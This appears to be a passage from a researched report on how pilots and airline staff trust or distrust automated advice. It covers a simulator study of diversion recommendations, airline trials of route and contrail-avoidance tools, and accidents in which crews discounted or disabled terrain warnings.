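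Preparation also helped less when pilots faced a different emergency from the one they had prepared for. Securing the failed engine took several minutes while the aircraft flew on, and pilots then had to look at the airports again. When Hamburg closed, pilots needed an airport near Hamburg, but they had been preparing for a quick landing. They were in no hurry in that scenario, and decision times did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = 0.66).

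### Hanover

In the first two scenarios, all 16 pilots who saw recommendations chose the airport the tool ranked first. Most of the pilots who saw no recommendations chose the same airports. Thirty-one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, although the researchers had expected disagreement over it. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro, but the patient's condition and the shorter flight outweighed that preference. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that pilots reject good advice.

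The third scenario tested whether pilots would follow bad advice. Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as overreliant if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic. When pilots said they would ask air traffic control about the traffic, the researchers told them that Hanover was already running out of capacity.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic | Avoided Hanover for other reasons |
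|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Continuous | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to make this mistake as pilots without AI. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.92 to 39, so it includes the possibility that recommendations make the mistake slightly less likely. A ratio of 39 would be possible only if fewer than 3% of pilots without AI made the mistake.

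The interval is so wide mainly because the ratio divides by the baseline group's rate, and only one pilot in that group chose Hanover. If one more had, the ratio would have dropped from 6 to 3, and the p value would have risen from 0.02 to about 0.07. The researchers also compared three versions with the baseline. A common correction for three comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which their result narrowly misses. The interval includes 1 even though the test was significant because the researchers calculated the interval with an approximation that works poorly for groups of eight.

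The ratio may also exaggerate how much the recommendations narrowed pilots' thinking. Two baseline pilots avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer, and never mentioned traffic. Five of eight baseline pilots named traffic as a reason, compared with two of eight pilots with recommendations, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Part of the harm may have come just from listing Hanover first.

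Still, an effect in this direction is plausible. It fits the 1994 experiment, in which pilots who received a poor route from the computer chose it somewhat more often. The pilots' comments also support it. Three of the eight pilots with recommendations set them aside and looked for their own options, and two of those three were the ones who thought of the traffic. The other five had heard the same warning about what the AI ignored, but none of them asked what was missing.

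The evidence that continuous support reduces this overreliance is weaker. Zhang and Reicherts say that it did, but the difference between six pilots out of eight with recommendations and four or three out of eight with continuous support could easily be due to chance. The combined version looks promising because five of its eight users thought of the traffic, as many as in the baseline group, but a larger experiment would have to confirm that.

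### Red highlights and edited criteria

The continuous version made no recommendations, yet half of its users chose Hanover without considering the traffic. The tool's colours may partly explain this. Several airports, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways with "medium to good" braking, which the tool marked in red. Baseline pilots saw the same braking report without the colour and either called it not critical or did not comment on it. Many pilots with an AI version also judged it not critical but found the red hard to ignore. One said she had looked at Hanover because of the red, even though the braking at the other airports was fine.

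The software influenced her even though she disagreed with it. Seven pilots said in the interviews that highlights must make sense to be useful, but a session included too few red highlights to show whether pilots would eventually stop looking at them.

The versions with recommendations also let pilots change the criteria. Some did so when they disagreed with a limit or when the airport they favoured was missing from the list. They relaxed or removed criteria they thought unimportant, and if the tool then recommended their airport, they took that as confirmation. This is a weak check, because the pilot has changed the criteria until the tool recommends the airport he already favoured. One pilot could not get the tool to recommend his airport, so he reconsidered his choice.

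Zhang and colleagues think editing kept some pilots using the tool when they would otherwise have ignored or rejected it. A designer could keep the feature and also show the original ranking, so that pilots can see how much they had to change to get the answer they wanted.

### What the pilots said afterwards

Thirty of the 32 pilots said the tool's greatest value was the quick overview of a large amount of information, which even the baseline version gave them. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. One pilot who had used the combined version worried about how quickly a crew would accept a recommendation: "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover." All the pilots accepted the hints, though they objected to some of the highlights.

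Two pilots warned that having to double-check recommendations could cancel the benefit of receiving them. One was the pilot who expected to "need ages to figure it all out." He had used the baseline version, so he was predicting rather than describing his own experience. The decision times support his prediction for the medical emergency but not for the engine failure.

The most common question, from 17 pilots, was what the system took into account, such as whether the runway margin allowed for the effects of a technical failure. Only three asked why the system had recommended an airport, and four asked how it weighted the criteria, so explaining the algorithm would have answered few of their questions. A note beside Hanover that the score leaves out traffic would have been more relevant, and might work better than the general warning at the start of the session, but the experiment did not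 include one.

Some pilots wanted the software to hold back its recommendation until they had made their own choice. One captain compared this with how he works with a first officer. He keeps his preference to himself at first, because otherwise the first officer may simply agree, and he wants his mistakes pointed out. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such delays reduced overreliance, but users disliked them. In a cabin fire, the delay could do more harm than good.

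Software built on language models could instead comment on the pilot's own plan. Members of the team tried this approach with investment decisions in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025). One version recommended funds, while the other asked participants to describe their own plan and then gave feedback on it. Zhang and Reicherts report that participants built slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades when using the second version, but preferences were evenly split. Writing out a plan also takes effort that a crew may not be able to spare.

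Other developers have continued to work on recommendations. *LeRAAT* (2025) connects a language model to X-Plane, the flight simulator the Munich team used, to advise pilots during failures. Its developers suggest that language models could recommend an alternate airport based on the aircraft's failures and the weather. Professional pilots have taken part in a first evaluation.

### One session and many months

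Each pilot in the Munich experiment made three decisions in one session of about 90 minutes. A single session is too short to show trust wearing down over months. Most pilots also had no error to react to, because they announced an airport but did not fly there. Those who chose Hanover without asking about the traffic did not experience the queue. The researchers recorded choices, times and comments but did not track trust from one scenario to the next.

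Zhang's dissertation describes a longer experiment, in which 47 people read 50 short biographies and decided each person's profession with the help of an AI. One group did all 50 in one session, while the other did them in ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. In both groups, people agreed with the AI more as they went on, followed more of its wrong answers and took less time. This growing reliance is the opposite of what the four-step sequence predicts.

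A wrong guess about someone's profession has no consequences, though, so a pilot who has spent half an hour circling over Hanover has more reason to remember the mistake. In two further experiments in the dissertation, people relied on the AI less appropriately when decisions were hard. In the larger experiment, with 200 participants, explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when decisions were easy but helped less as they became harder. Zhang suggests that people who are very unsure of the answer have little to go on except the recommendation.

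Pilots know much more about airports than these participants knew about the people in the biographies, so they may rely more on their own judgement in difficult cases. To find out whether pilots' trust declines, researchers would have to follow crews over months of flights with the same tool and make sure the crews learn when it was wrong.

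## How often airline staff used recommended routes in daily service

In the trials with the fullest counts, airline staff left most of the recommended routes unused. Staff at work can ignore the advice, whereas pilots in a simulator study look at it because the researchers have asked them to. Dynamic Weather Routes, a NASA tool that finds shortcuts for aircraft already in flight, proposed new routes for 6,112 American Airlines flights in about 15 months. NASA credited the tool with saving time on 260 of them. In 2025, the airline's dispatchers could choose contrail-avoiding routes for 1,232 flights, and 112 flew them as planned.

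Distrust could explain such low numbers, but so could a lack of time to look at the recommendations, poor recommendations, or air traffic controllers refusing changes that staff had accepted. An airline whose staff lack time needs more people or fewer recommendations, and one with poor recommendations needs better software, but neither remedy would do much about distrust.

### Shortcuts around storms

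Airlines and the FAA plan detours around thunderstorms an hour or two ahead, with a wide margin because the forecast may be wrong. The storms then move or weaken while the people who could shorten the detour are busy with other flights. *Dynamic Weather Routes* (McNally, 2013) describes a ground-based tool that looks for these missed shortcuts. On one flight from Atlanta to Denver, the filed route ran much further south than the weather required, and the tool found a change that would save about 24 minutes.

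That example comes from *Improving Operational Acceptability of Dynamic Weather Routes*, by Evans, Sridhar and McNally, which also describes the search. The software updates its proposals every 12 seconds. A proposed route leaves the current one about five minutes ahead of the aircraft, passes through at most two extra waypoints and rejoins the filed route further on. The software checks it against storms, other aircraft, crowded sectors, restricted airspace and FAA routing rules. If the change would save more than a set minimum, the flight appears on a list.

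At American's operations centre in Fort Worth, a coordinator who handles air traffic matters for the airline received the list. The coordinator passed good routes to the flight's dispatcher, who sent them to the crew as a text message, and the crew asked the controller for clearance. The five-minute lead was meant to give all four people time to act, but if they took longer, the aircraft had already passed the start of the shortcut.

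McNally's slides give the counts from July 31, 2012 to November 5, 2013. The table divides the 6,112 flights by where the advice stopped.

| What happened to the advice | Flights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Airline staff did not evaluate it | 4,751 | 78% |
| They evaluated it and cancelled it | 449 | 7% |
| They evaluated it and rejected it | 104 | 2% |
| They accepted it, but no savings followed | 548 | 9% |
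| They accepted it, and savings followed | 260 | 4% |

Staff evaluated 1,361 routes and accepted 808, or 59%. They explicitly rejected 104, about one for every eight they accepted. So although only 4% of the advice led to savings, that doesn't necessarily mean staff had no faith in the tool.

### Advice that nobody opened

McNally says the airline did not evaluate more routes mainly because of staffing, and Evans and colleagues also cite high workload. Bad weather makes this worse because it produces more shortcuts and more work at the same time.

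McNally compared 34 days with heavy storms and counted American Airlines as using the tool on the 16 days when it evaluated more than 20% of the potential savings. On the other 18 days, it evaluated less. The tool offered more savings on average on the days when staff used it less, about 440 minutes a day compared with 366 on the days counted as use.

Part of that difference follows from the definition. A coordinator who evaluates the same number of routes every day will evaluate less than 20% of the recommended routes on the days with the most recommendations. But limited time would also lead staff to neglect a tool in this way when it could help most, even if they trusted it completely.

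The airline lost less by skipping the advice than the table might suggest. The savings credited to the tool totaled 1,241 minutes of flying time, or about 55 seconds for each route that staff evaluated. McNally values a minute at roughly $150, so an average evaluation was worth about $137. That would easily pay for a few minutes of a coordinator's time on a quiet day, but during a storm the coordinator may better use those minutes on a flight that needs rerouting to avoid danger.

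Even the 1,241 minutes may overstate the tool's effect. McNally assumed that the tool was responsible whenever a controller changed a flight's route after the airline had accepted a shortcut. The savings counted this way were 28% of those predicted for the accepted routes. But flights of all airlines in the area obtained about 30% of the potential savings through ordinary requests and clearances, without the tool.

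The 34 storm days provide better evidence that the tool helped. American's flights achieved 25% of the potential savings on days when the airline used the tool and 15% on days when it didn't. The airline did not choose the days at random, so easier conditions could explain part of the gap. A later paper on the trial's first two years, also called *Dynamic Weather Routes*, found that American's flights saved about 20% more than other airlines' flights when the tool was in use.

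### Routes that staff turned down

When staff rejected a route, their main objections were specific to that route: it crossed a stream of arriving aircraft, passed too close to a storm, conflicted with one of the FAA's standard detours or entered congested airspace. The software checked for some of these problems, but staff evidently judged them differently or had information it lacked, as pilots did when they expected a queue at Hanover.

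The rejected routes also had larger predicted savings than the accepted ones, an average of 7.2 minutes against 5.4. This may be because a shortcut can look unusually good when the software underestimates whatever makes it unusable. If so, a tool that lists the largest savings first would show staff a disproportionate number of bad proposals. McNally planned to improve the tool's filtering and add a way to handle merging arrivals.

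Evans and colleagues left the 449 cancelled routes out of their analysis because dispatchers may cancel for reasons unrelated to the route, such as workload. Staff rejected 41% of the routes they evaluated if all the cancellations were really rejections, and 11% of the routes they either accepted or rejected if none were.

### What controllers did with accepted routes

Of the 808 accepted routes, 548 produced no savings. McNally attributes this to arrival streams and the need for neighbouring control centres to coordinate. The slides do not count the crews who received a message and decided not to request the change, so we cannot tell from these figures whether a pilot doubted a route or a controller refused it.

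Evans and colleagues also write that when a controller changed a route after the airline accepted a proposal, the change usually did not match the proposal exactly. They suspected that controllers preferred familiar routes. To test this, they compared proposals from 29 days in 2014 with the routes aircraft flew in April 2015.

In the comparison, each route was a set of segments, and a route counted as familiar if aircraft had flown all of them. The table shows the share of routes that were familiar.

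| Decision | Accepted routes | Rejected routes |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers, all routes | 73% | 42% |
| Dispatchers, routes with an extra waypoint | 25% | 59% |
| Controllers, all routes | 96% | 66% |
| Controllers, routes with an extra waypoint | 93% | 25% |

Dispatchers do not seem to have cared much whether a route was familiar, at least when it had an extra waypoint, but controllers apparently did. However, when a controller replaced a proposed route with another, Evans and colleagues counted the proposal as rejected and the controller's route as accepted. The 96% therefore largely describes the routes that controllers like to issue, and does not show that they would have approved a proposal if it had been more familiar.

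Evans and colleagues also worked out how the tool could offer familiar routes. They took 50 proposals from half an hour of traffic in May 2013 and looked for commonly flown routes nearby. They found acceptable ones for 42 flights, with an average saving of 10.5 minutes instead of 11.3. For the flight from Atlanta to Denver, moving one waypoint gave a route of well-used segments and reduced the saving by less than a minute.

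Proposing a familiar route that saves a little less time is worthwhile if controllers approve such routes slightly more often. At a 40% approval rate, a proposal that would save 11.3 minutes saves 4.5 minutes on average. A familiar route that would save 10.5 minutes matches that average if controllers approve it 43% of the time. When the researchers gave familiarity priority over time, the average saving from an approved route fell to 8.9 minutes, and controllers would have to approve about 51% of proposals to save the same 4.5 minutes.

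For future work, Evans and colleagues proposed using machine learning to find out which features of a route matter most, such as the time saved, the congestion along it or its distance from storms, and then to predict whether dispatchers and controllers would accept it. Filtering routes this way could save staff from opening proposals that are unlikely to be accepted, but it could also hide good routes that are unusual.

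### Advice sent directly to pilots

NASA's Traffic Aware Planner runs on the pilots' tablet and looks for changes of route or altitude that would save time or fuel. Pilots have long asked controllers for shortcuts, often by rule of thumb and without knowing what other traffic is in the way. The planner receives the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast, so it can leave out requests that a controller would probably refuse.

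*Traffic Aware Planner (TAP) Flight Evaluation*, by Maris, Haynes and colleagues, describes the trial flights of November 2013. Nine pilots used the planner for 26 hours in a small business aircraft over the eastern United States. They sent controllers 12 requests based on its advice. Nine were approved, and all nine saved time or fuel.

The pilots mostly rated their workload below three on a ten-point scale and gave the planner 81 out of 100 for ease of use. Maris and colleagues conclude that using it added no mental load, but their test was very unlikely to show any because a safety pilot flew the aircraft. On the way out, the pilots being tested only operated the planner, following a script. On the way back, they also handled the radio and watched the weather, and their workload ratings rose a little. None of them flew without the planner for comparison.

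The trial also showed how the advice could go wrong. In turbulence, broadcast data on aircraft climb and descent rates became so erratic that the planner could have proposed a route that conflicted with traffic. The planner also lacked accurate performance data for the test aircraft, so it used adjusted figures for a generic jet. A crew would see only the result, a proposal that was wrong or kept changing.

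Alaska Airlines then tried the planner on passenger flights. The airline first ran it in the background, before any pilots saw its advice, to check that its proposals were reasonable, according to Wing, Burke and colleagues in *Initial Implementation and Operational Use of TASAR in Alaska Airlines Flight Operations*. This spared pilots some early errors that might have damaged their trust. The evaluation itself ran from July 24, 2018 to April 30, 2019 on three Boeing 737s, according to Henderson, Wing and Ballard (2019) in *Alaska Airlines TASAR Operational Evaluation*. Defence Industries reports 119 flights in *NASA Langley Technology Selected as R&D 100 Winner*.

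NASA reported that the planner recommended a new route on five of the first six flights. Underwood and Ballard (2021) explain in *Environmental Benefits Assessment of the Traffic Aware Strategic Aircrew Requests Concept* that NASA calculated the published savings from flights on which the crew had made a request inspired by the planner. The calculation left out flights on which a crew looked at the advice and did nothing, so the savings can't show how often crews ignored the advice.

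The evaluation also provides little evidence about ordinary pilots. A trained Alaska technical pilot operated the planner from one of the two front seats on only 24% of the evaluated flights. On the rest, an intern, a NASA researcher or a technical pilot operated it from the spare seat behind and passed suggestions to the crew.

Flights of more than two hours saved an average of 74 gallons of fuel when a technical pilot operated the planner from a front seat, compared with 39 gallons across all operators. If technical pilots in front also operated the planner on 24% of these longer flights, flights with the operator in the spare seat saved an average of about 28 gallons. Underwood and Ballard suggest that pilots use the planner differently when they are responsible for it themselves. Crews may also have acted on fewer suggestions when an intern was giving them, or technical pilots may have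 been better at using the software.

Underwood and Ballard expect crews in normal use to check a proposed change against the aircraft's certified systems, such as the weather radar, and at some airlines to consult the dispatcher. Cross-checking alone would therefore not be a sign of distrust here either.

### Flyways at Alaska Airlines

In mid-2020, Alaska Airlines dispatchers began a six-month trial of Flyways, a system from the start-up Airspace Intelligence. Flyways uses machine learning to predict weather and traffic, and proposes better routes for planned and active flights. *Alaska Airlines Partners with Airspace Intelligence to Optimize Air Traffic Flow* (Alaska Business Magazine, 2021) reports that Flyways found a possible improvement for 64% of the airline's mainline flights, and that dispatchers "evaluated and accepted" 32% of its recommendations. If Flyways made one recommendation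 for each of those flights, dispatchers would have accepted one for about a fifth of all mainline flights.

The other 68% may include recommendations that dispatchers never opened, so it is not a rejection rate. The pandemic had also reduced flying considerably, which may have given dispatchers more time than usual to look at recommendations and controllers more room to approve them. The 32% figure may therefore not be typical of a normal year.

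The airline was satisfied enough to sign a contract for several years. Karen Kwon reports in *Aerospace America* that, by the airline's own calculation, Flyways saved an average of 2.7 minutes per flight between January and September 2022. Over those nine months it avoided 6,866 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 763 tonnes a month, compared with 4,600 tons over the six-month trial, or about 767 tons a month.

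Total savings held steady for two years, which gives no sign that dispatchers had given up on the software. But the airline presumably flew much more in 2022, so the saving per flight probably fell. Dispatchers might have accepted a smaller share of the recommendations, or heavier air traffic might have left fewer shortcuts. An acceptance rate for 2022 would help explain the fall, but the airline published figures only for time and emissions.

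Flyways prompts dispatchers for a reason when they dismiss a suggestion, such as the weather or a route that passes too close to something, and the developers use the answers to improve the software. They filter out some of these data because software trained only to suggest what dispatchers would accept would stop finding routes the dispatchers had not thought of.

Alaska also addressed an objection unrelated to the quality of the advice, that Flyways would replace dispatchers. Pasha Saleh, who brought the developers to the airline, told Kwon that the company made sure "from day one" that the dispatchers' union knew this was not the intent.

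### The contrail trial

Contrails are ice clouds that form behind aircraft in cold, humid air. Some last for hours and trap heat, especially at night, and a small change of altitude can often prevent them. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether American Airlines dispatchers would plan such changes in their normal work. Google supplied the contrail forecasts, and Flightkeys built them into the planning software the dispatchers already used.

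The trial covered night flights from the United States to Europe between January and May 2025. Every two or three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each pair of cities to the trial group or a control group. When a flight in the trial group was likely to cause enough warming, the software marked it with an orange border and offered one contrail-avoiding plan beside one or more ordinary plans.

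Dispatchers released the contrail plan for 190 of the 1,232 eligible flights (15.4%), and crews flew 112 of those as planned. Those 112 flights were 9.1% of the eligible flights, although Sankar and colleagues give the figure as 7.8%. They produced 62% less contrail per kilometre than the control group. Across all 1,232 flights, the reduction was 11.6%.

In interviews after the trial, dispatchers gave several reasons for choosing an ordinary plan:

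- Some contrail plans had the aircraft climb or descend in the middle of the flight, which is safe but which dispatchers and crews preferred to avoid.
- The airline likes its flights to follow the organized tracks across the North Atlantic. The software normally makes this easy, but for technical reasons that feature did not work with contrail plans.
- Some routes had turbulence.
- Dispatchers used the plans less when they or the crew were busy.

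The software also showed the areas to avoid only from above, although the plans often avoided them by changing altitude. Dispatchers found it hard to see why the software had made certain adjustments. In two or three cases, a dispatcher who was willing to use a contrail plan but could not see its purpose edited it and unknowingly sent the flight through the area it was supposed to avoid.

The software began planning about 24 hours before departure, and the contrail forecast changed as new weather data arrived, so a dispatcher could start work on a contrail plan for a flight that no longer needed one. This inconsistency might wear down trust, but Sankar and colleagues mention it as a problem for their analysis and do not report that dispatchers complained.

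Dispatchers had little to gain personally from the plans. Their priorities were safety, then efficiency, then contrails. In *The Flight Dispatcher role*, Alan Pechman, a senior manager in American's dispatch department, says that participation was voluntary for dispatchers and captains, and that the airline did not ask dispatchers to judge the climate effect. Dispatchers received a bulletin about the trial two days before it began. The airline hoped for 200 contrail-avoiding flights, so the 190 releases nearly met its goal, though they were few compared with 1,232.

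The 78 flights that deviated from a released contrail plan are hard to interpret for the same reason as the 548 accepted shortcuts. A controller might have refused an altitude, a captain might have preferred another, or the aircraft might have climbed late through a humid layer. Sankar and colleagues do not separate these cases. They suggest showing pilots the contrail forecast so they understand the reason for each manoeuvre.

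Cathay Pacific has since made contrail forecasts available in the cockpit. Armada and Vogler (2026), in *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific*, report that the airline selected more than 100 flights and that more than 80 followed contrail-avoiding routes. This rate is far higher than American's, but the cockpit display is not the only possible reason. Cathay targeted particular flights, while American's software marked every flight that passed a threshold and left the choice to whoever was on duty. American is not yet making contrail avoidance a routine part of flight planning, according to Newser's *American Airlines Now Using AI to Keep Climate Honest*.

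Sankar and colleagues also suggest that more flights might avoid contrails if dispatchers saw only plans that take contrails into account. This would probably raise the number of such flights, but it would not show that dispatchers had more confidence in the plans.

### Looking for distrust

American's use of Dynamic Weather Routes seems to have grown, whereas it should have declined if repeated bad advice had driven staff away. By early November 2013, 260 flights had achieved savings with the tool. The two-year paper counts 526 such flights between January 2013 and September 2014. At least 266 of those must have come after early November 2013, an average of at least 24 a month, compared with about 17 a month before. Staff accepted 59% of evaluated routes in McNally's count and 65% in the later count by Evans and colleagues.

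This comparison is rough because the periods overlap and the researchers may have counted differently. More staff or worse weather could also have raised the numbers. Still, it is the closest thing in these trials to a record of use over time, and it does not fit the four-step sequence.

Distrust might also be part of the reason nobody evaluated the advice for 4,751 flights. People make time for a task partly based on what they expect to gain from it, so a coordinator who has opened several useless proposals may stop opening them and, if asked, truthfully answer that there was no time.

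The interviews in the contrail trial have a related weakness, because Sankar and colleagues spoke to dispatchers who had taken part, and they thank three for their insights who had released many contrail plans. Dispatchers who never released such a plan might have given other reasons, including doubts about the forecast. The newsletter Blue Lines, in *Can airlines avoid contrails?*, suggests that more confidence among dispatchers would lead to much wider use. That may be right, but Sankar and colleagues do not report lack of confidence as a reason.

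Controllers' refusals could make pilots distrust even good software. Underwood and Ballard warn that crews may stop making requests if controllers keep denying them. Evans and colleagues found that savings followed only 40% of the routes that dispatchers accepted. If a pilot blamed the software each time an accepted route produced no savings, trust in the earlier model would settle at 0.10 with the steep values and 0.31 with the milder ones. Pilots may be more forgiving, since they know that controllers refuse requests for many reasons. None of these trials measured pilots' trust.

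An airline could run a better test by checking whether a dispatcher opens fewer proposals in the weeks after a bad one, compared with colleagues who have the same routes and workload. Routes need to match because some dispatchers in the contrail trial released far more of the plans than others, partly because they handled different routes. Flyways already collects reasons for dismissals, so its developers may have much of the necessary data.

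## Cockpit warnings that crews learned to discount

None of the airline trials followed the same crews for long enough to show whether bad advice made them stop using the recommendations. Cockpit warnings have a much longer record. Airliners have carried terrain warnings since the 1970s, and accident investigators can often reconstruct second by second what a crew did when one sounded. In several accidents the warning was right and the crew reacted late or not at all, which is the expected end of the four-step sequence. It is harder to show that earlier false warnings were the reason.

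### How the warnings work

The Ground Proximity Warning System (GPWS) uses a radar altimeter to measure the aircraft's height above the ground directly below. If the ground is rising too fast or the aircraft is sinking too quickly, a recorded voice calls out a warning such as "pull up". The United States made the system compulsory on airliners in 1974 (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2025, *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck*). Because the altimeter pointed straight down, the system gave little notice of a steep mountain ahead.

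Its successor from the 1990s, Enhanced GPWS (EGPWS), compares the aircraft's position with a worldwide database of terrain, obstacles and runways. The position ideally comes from satellite navigation, according to SKYbrary's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Response to EGPWS*. Regulators call this type of equipment a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS).

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. It first alerts the pilots to an aircraft that may come too close. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

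According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, false alarms make people less willing to act when an alarm sounds, while missed hazards make them less willing to rely on the system when it is silent. Miller and colleagues attribute pilots' early doubts about GPWS to its inability to detect terrain ahead. Such doubts should make a crew watch the terrain more closely, which does little harm. Doubts caused by false alarms are more dangerous because they can delay a pull-up.

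### Why most warnings are false

Terrain hazards are so rare that even a very accurate system will mostly sound for nothing. Let h be the share of approaches with a real hazard, d the chance that the system detects it, and f the chance of a warning on a safe approach. The chance that a given warning is real is

P = hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

Suppose one approach in 10,000 has a real hazard, and a warning system detects 99% of hazards but also sounds on 1% of safe approaches. In a million approaches, the system would correctly warn of 99 of the 100 hazards and give 9,999 false warnings. About one warning in 102 would be real.

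Perfect detection would barely improve this, to one in 101. The false-alarm rate matters far more, as the table shows by varying it while keeping the hazard and the 99% detection rate the same.

| False alarms per safe approach | Warnings per million approaches | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,089 | 1 in 1,011 |
| 1% | 10,098 | 1 in 102 |
| 0.1% | 1,099 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 199 | 1 in 2 |

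Crews should obey a warning even when only one in 102 is real. By the earlier rule for when a check is worth making, a climb is worthwhile if a crash is more than 102 times as bad as a needless climb, which it obviously is. A pilot who believes that a warning is probably false may have perfectly calibrated trust, but would be wrong to wait because of that belief.

The same arithmetic applies to route advisers that propose a diversion unprompted, as the German Aerospace Center's Intelligent Pilot Advisory System is meant to do. Suppose the destination becomes unusable on one flight in 500, and the software again detects 99% of these cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of other flights. About one proposal in six is then justified. A needless diversion costs much more than a needless climb, so the crew has to check each proposal. False alarms are less of a problem when a crew opens the software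 after an engine failure, because the rare event has already happened.

Modern terrain warnings are far less frequent than in the worked example. FlightGlobal reports that the UK Civil Aviation Authority found about 26 alerts per million flights, and that the manufacturer Honeywell's analysis of 500,000 flights in 2005 suggested up to 60. At those rates, a pilot who makes 500 flights a year would get one every 33 to 77 years. Few airline pilots can have learned from their own flights to discount such warnings, though they could pick up the attitude from colleagues.

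The authority still worried that false and nuisance warnings would make crews react more slowly, and earlier research had shown that pilots often delayed their response. In one year of UK flight data, the authority found 54 "hard" warnings, of which 12 were genuine, according to FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots*. It estimated that, overall, there were seven false or nuisance warnings for each genuine one.

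Honeywell's engineers expected pilots to respond to "pull up" much more often than to milder alerts, but the response rates in the company's recordings were very similar for most types, the Flight Safety Foundation reports. The recordings stop ten seconds after each alert, so a pilot who took longer counts as not having responded.

### When crews began to check first

Early GPWS gave many more needless warnings. In 1981, the US National Transportation Safety Board described the consequences in a letter to the FAA, *Safety Recommendations A-81-19 and -20*, which draws on a Boeing training paper called "The Delayed Response Syndrome". At first, crews received nuisance and unwanted warnings on as many as one approach in ten. They began to check each warning against their instruments, or by looking outside in clear weather, before acting on it.

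Pilots normally respond to a critical warning within 1 to 4 seconds, depending on workload, but flight and voice recorders showed that they took 5 to 15 seconds or longer to respond to "pull up". An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute loses 375 feet in 15 seconds.

This is the best evidence from real cockpits that repeated false alarms lead to cross-checking and delay. However, Boeing inferred that false alarms were the cause, and it also offered another explanation. Most of the warnings sounded while a controller was guiding the aircraft by radar, so crews had good reason to think the aircraft's altitude was safe and needed time to get over the shock. Training made the problem worse, because some practice approaches set off the warning even when crews flew them as intended.

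The letter followed two accidents with Boeing 727s. Near Pensacola, Florida, in May 1978, the warning sounded for nine seconds while the pilot continued his descent. The flight engineer then switched the warning off, mistakenly believing he had been ordered to, and the aircraft hit the water. The NTSB believed the crew would have avoided the crash if they had promptly followed the airline's procedure.

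In April 1980, a British charter flight hit a mountain ridge on Tenerife five seconds after the warning began. The pilot applied full thrust and reversed his turn, but he did not raise the nose, and a climb would have carried the aircraft over the ridge. He seems to have chosen the wrong manoeuvre rather than ignored the warning.

The NTSB wrote that the two accidents "may be indicative" of a tendency to question the system's reliability, but it cited no remark by either crew about earlier false warnings. The high nuisance rate and the slow responses are documented, but their role in these two accidents is inferred.

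Airlines' instructions were also inconsistent. The NTSB examined the procedures of 12 airlines. Eight required an immediate pull-up, but only five of those explained how to fly it. One airline told crews to pull up unless the warning was clearly due to a malfunction or there was clearly no hazard, which gave them a reason to check the warning first. The NTSB wanted every airline to require full thrust and the steepest possible climb at once, unless the crew could instantly see where the terrain was. It added that design improvements had by then virtually eliminated nuisance warnings.

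### Smolensk

On April 10, 2010, a Polish government Tu-154 carrying President Lech Kaczyński crashed in fog short of the runway at Smolensk, Russia, killing all 96 people on board. The Interstate Aviation Committee's *Final Report Tu-154M tail number 101, Republic of Poland* gives the times of the terrain warnings:

- **10:40:06.** "Terrain ahead" sounded for six seconds. Nobody in the cockpit commented or reacted.
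- **10:40:32.** "Terrain ahead" sounded again.
- **10:40:42.** "Pull up" began, and it continued until the impact. The aircraft kept descending on autopilot.
- **10:40:51.** The copilot called for a go-around, but the crew did not carry it out.
- **10:41:00.** The left wing hit a birch tree.

The committee calculated that a vigorous climb at 10:40:51, nine seconds into the "pull up" warning, would most probably have prevented the accident.

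The crew had reason to expect a false warning because Smolensk's military airfield was not in the system's database. The software can treat a normal landing at an unlisted airfield as a descent into the ground. The aircraft's manual called for crews to inhibit the terrain function in such cases, but this crew had left it on.

The first warning stopped when someone reset the captain's altimeter, raising its reading by about 165 metres. *Another Look at Smolensk* (Lacagnina, 2011) reports that a separate Polish investigation concluded the copilot had done this to "fool the TAWS". The Interstate Aviation Committee could not establish who had reset the altimeter or why, and thought that only the captain or the navigator could have reached it. If the Polish account is right, the crew silenced what it took for a nuisance alert and, in doing so, corrupted the altitude data used for later warnings.

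The committee lists poor training, poor teamwork, pressure to land and the presence of outsiders in the cockpit as causes of the Smolensk crash. Its account of the causes does not mention earlier false warnings. The crew ignored a correct warning, but it is only a supposition that past false alarms had taught them to do so.

The committee found that the immediate cause was the crew's failure to go to another airport after repeated reports that the weather was below the limits. The captain had already told an aide to the president that they would not be able to land, and was waiting for a decision on what to do next. A system that recommends diversions could have ranked the alternatives for him, but it could not have removed the pressure to land at Smolensk.

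### The circuit breaker at Trigana Air

Disuse is better documented at the Indonesian airline Trigana Air. On August 16, 2015, one of its ATR 42 turboprops hit a ridge at about 8,300 feet while approaching Oksibil, in Papua. The cockpit recording contains no terrain warning. Managers told investigators that some of the airline's pilots had begun pulling the warning system's circuit breaker to stop warnings they considered inappropriate, according to AeroInside's *Trigana AT42 enroute on Aug 16th 2015, aircraft collided with terrain*. FlightGlobal reports that the captain of the accident flight had this habit.

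The final report concludes that the breaker had "most probably" been pulled on the accident flight and the two flights before it. The investigators inferred this from the absence of the warning and of the automatic altitude calls, which were also absent on the two earlier approaches. They could not establish the breaker's actual position, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident ATR 42-300 PK-YRN, Sunday 16 August 2015*.

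Even if the circuit breaker had been left in, the warning might have come late or not at all, because the database had no high-resolution terrain data for Oksibil. The crew had also departed from the standard approach over mountains. Still, this is the closest known case to the whole sequence: nuisance alerts led pilots to disable the system, and it was probably off on the flight when they needed it.

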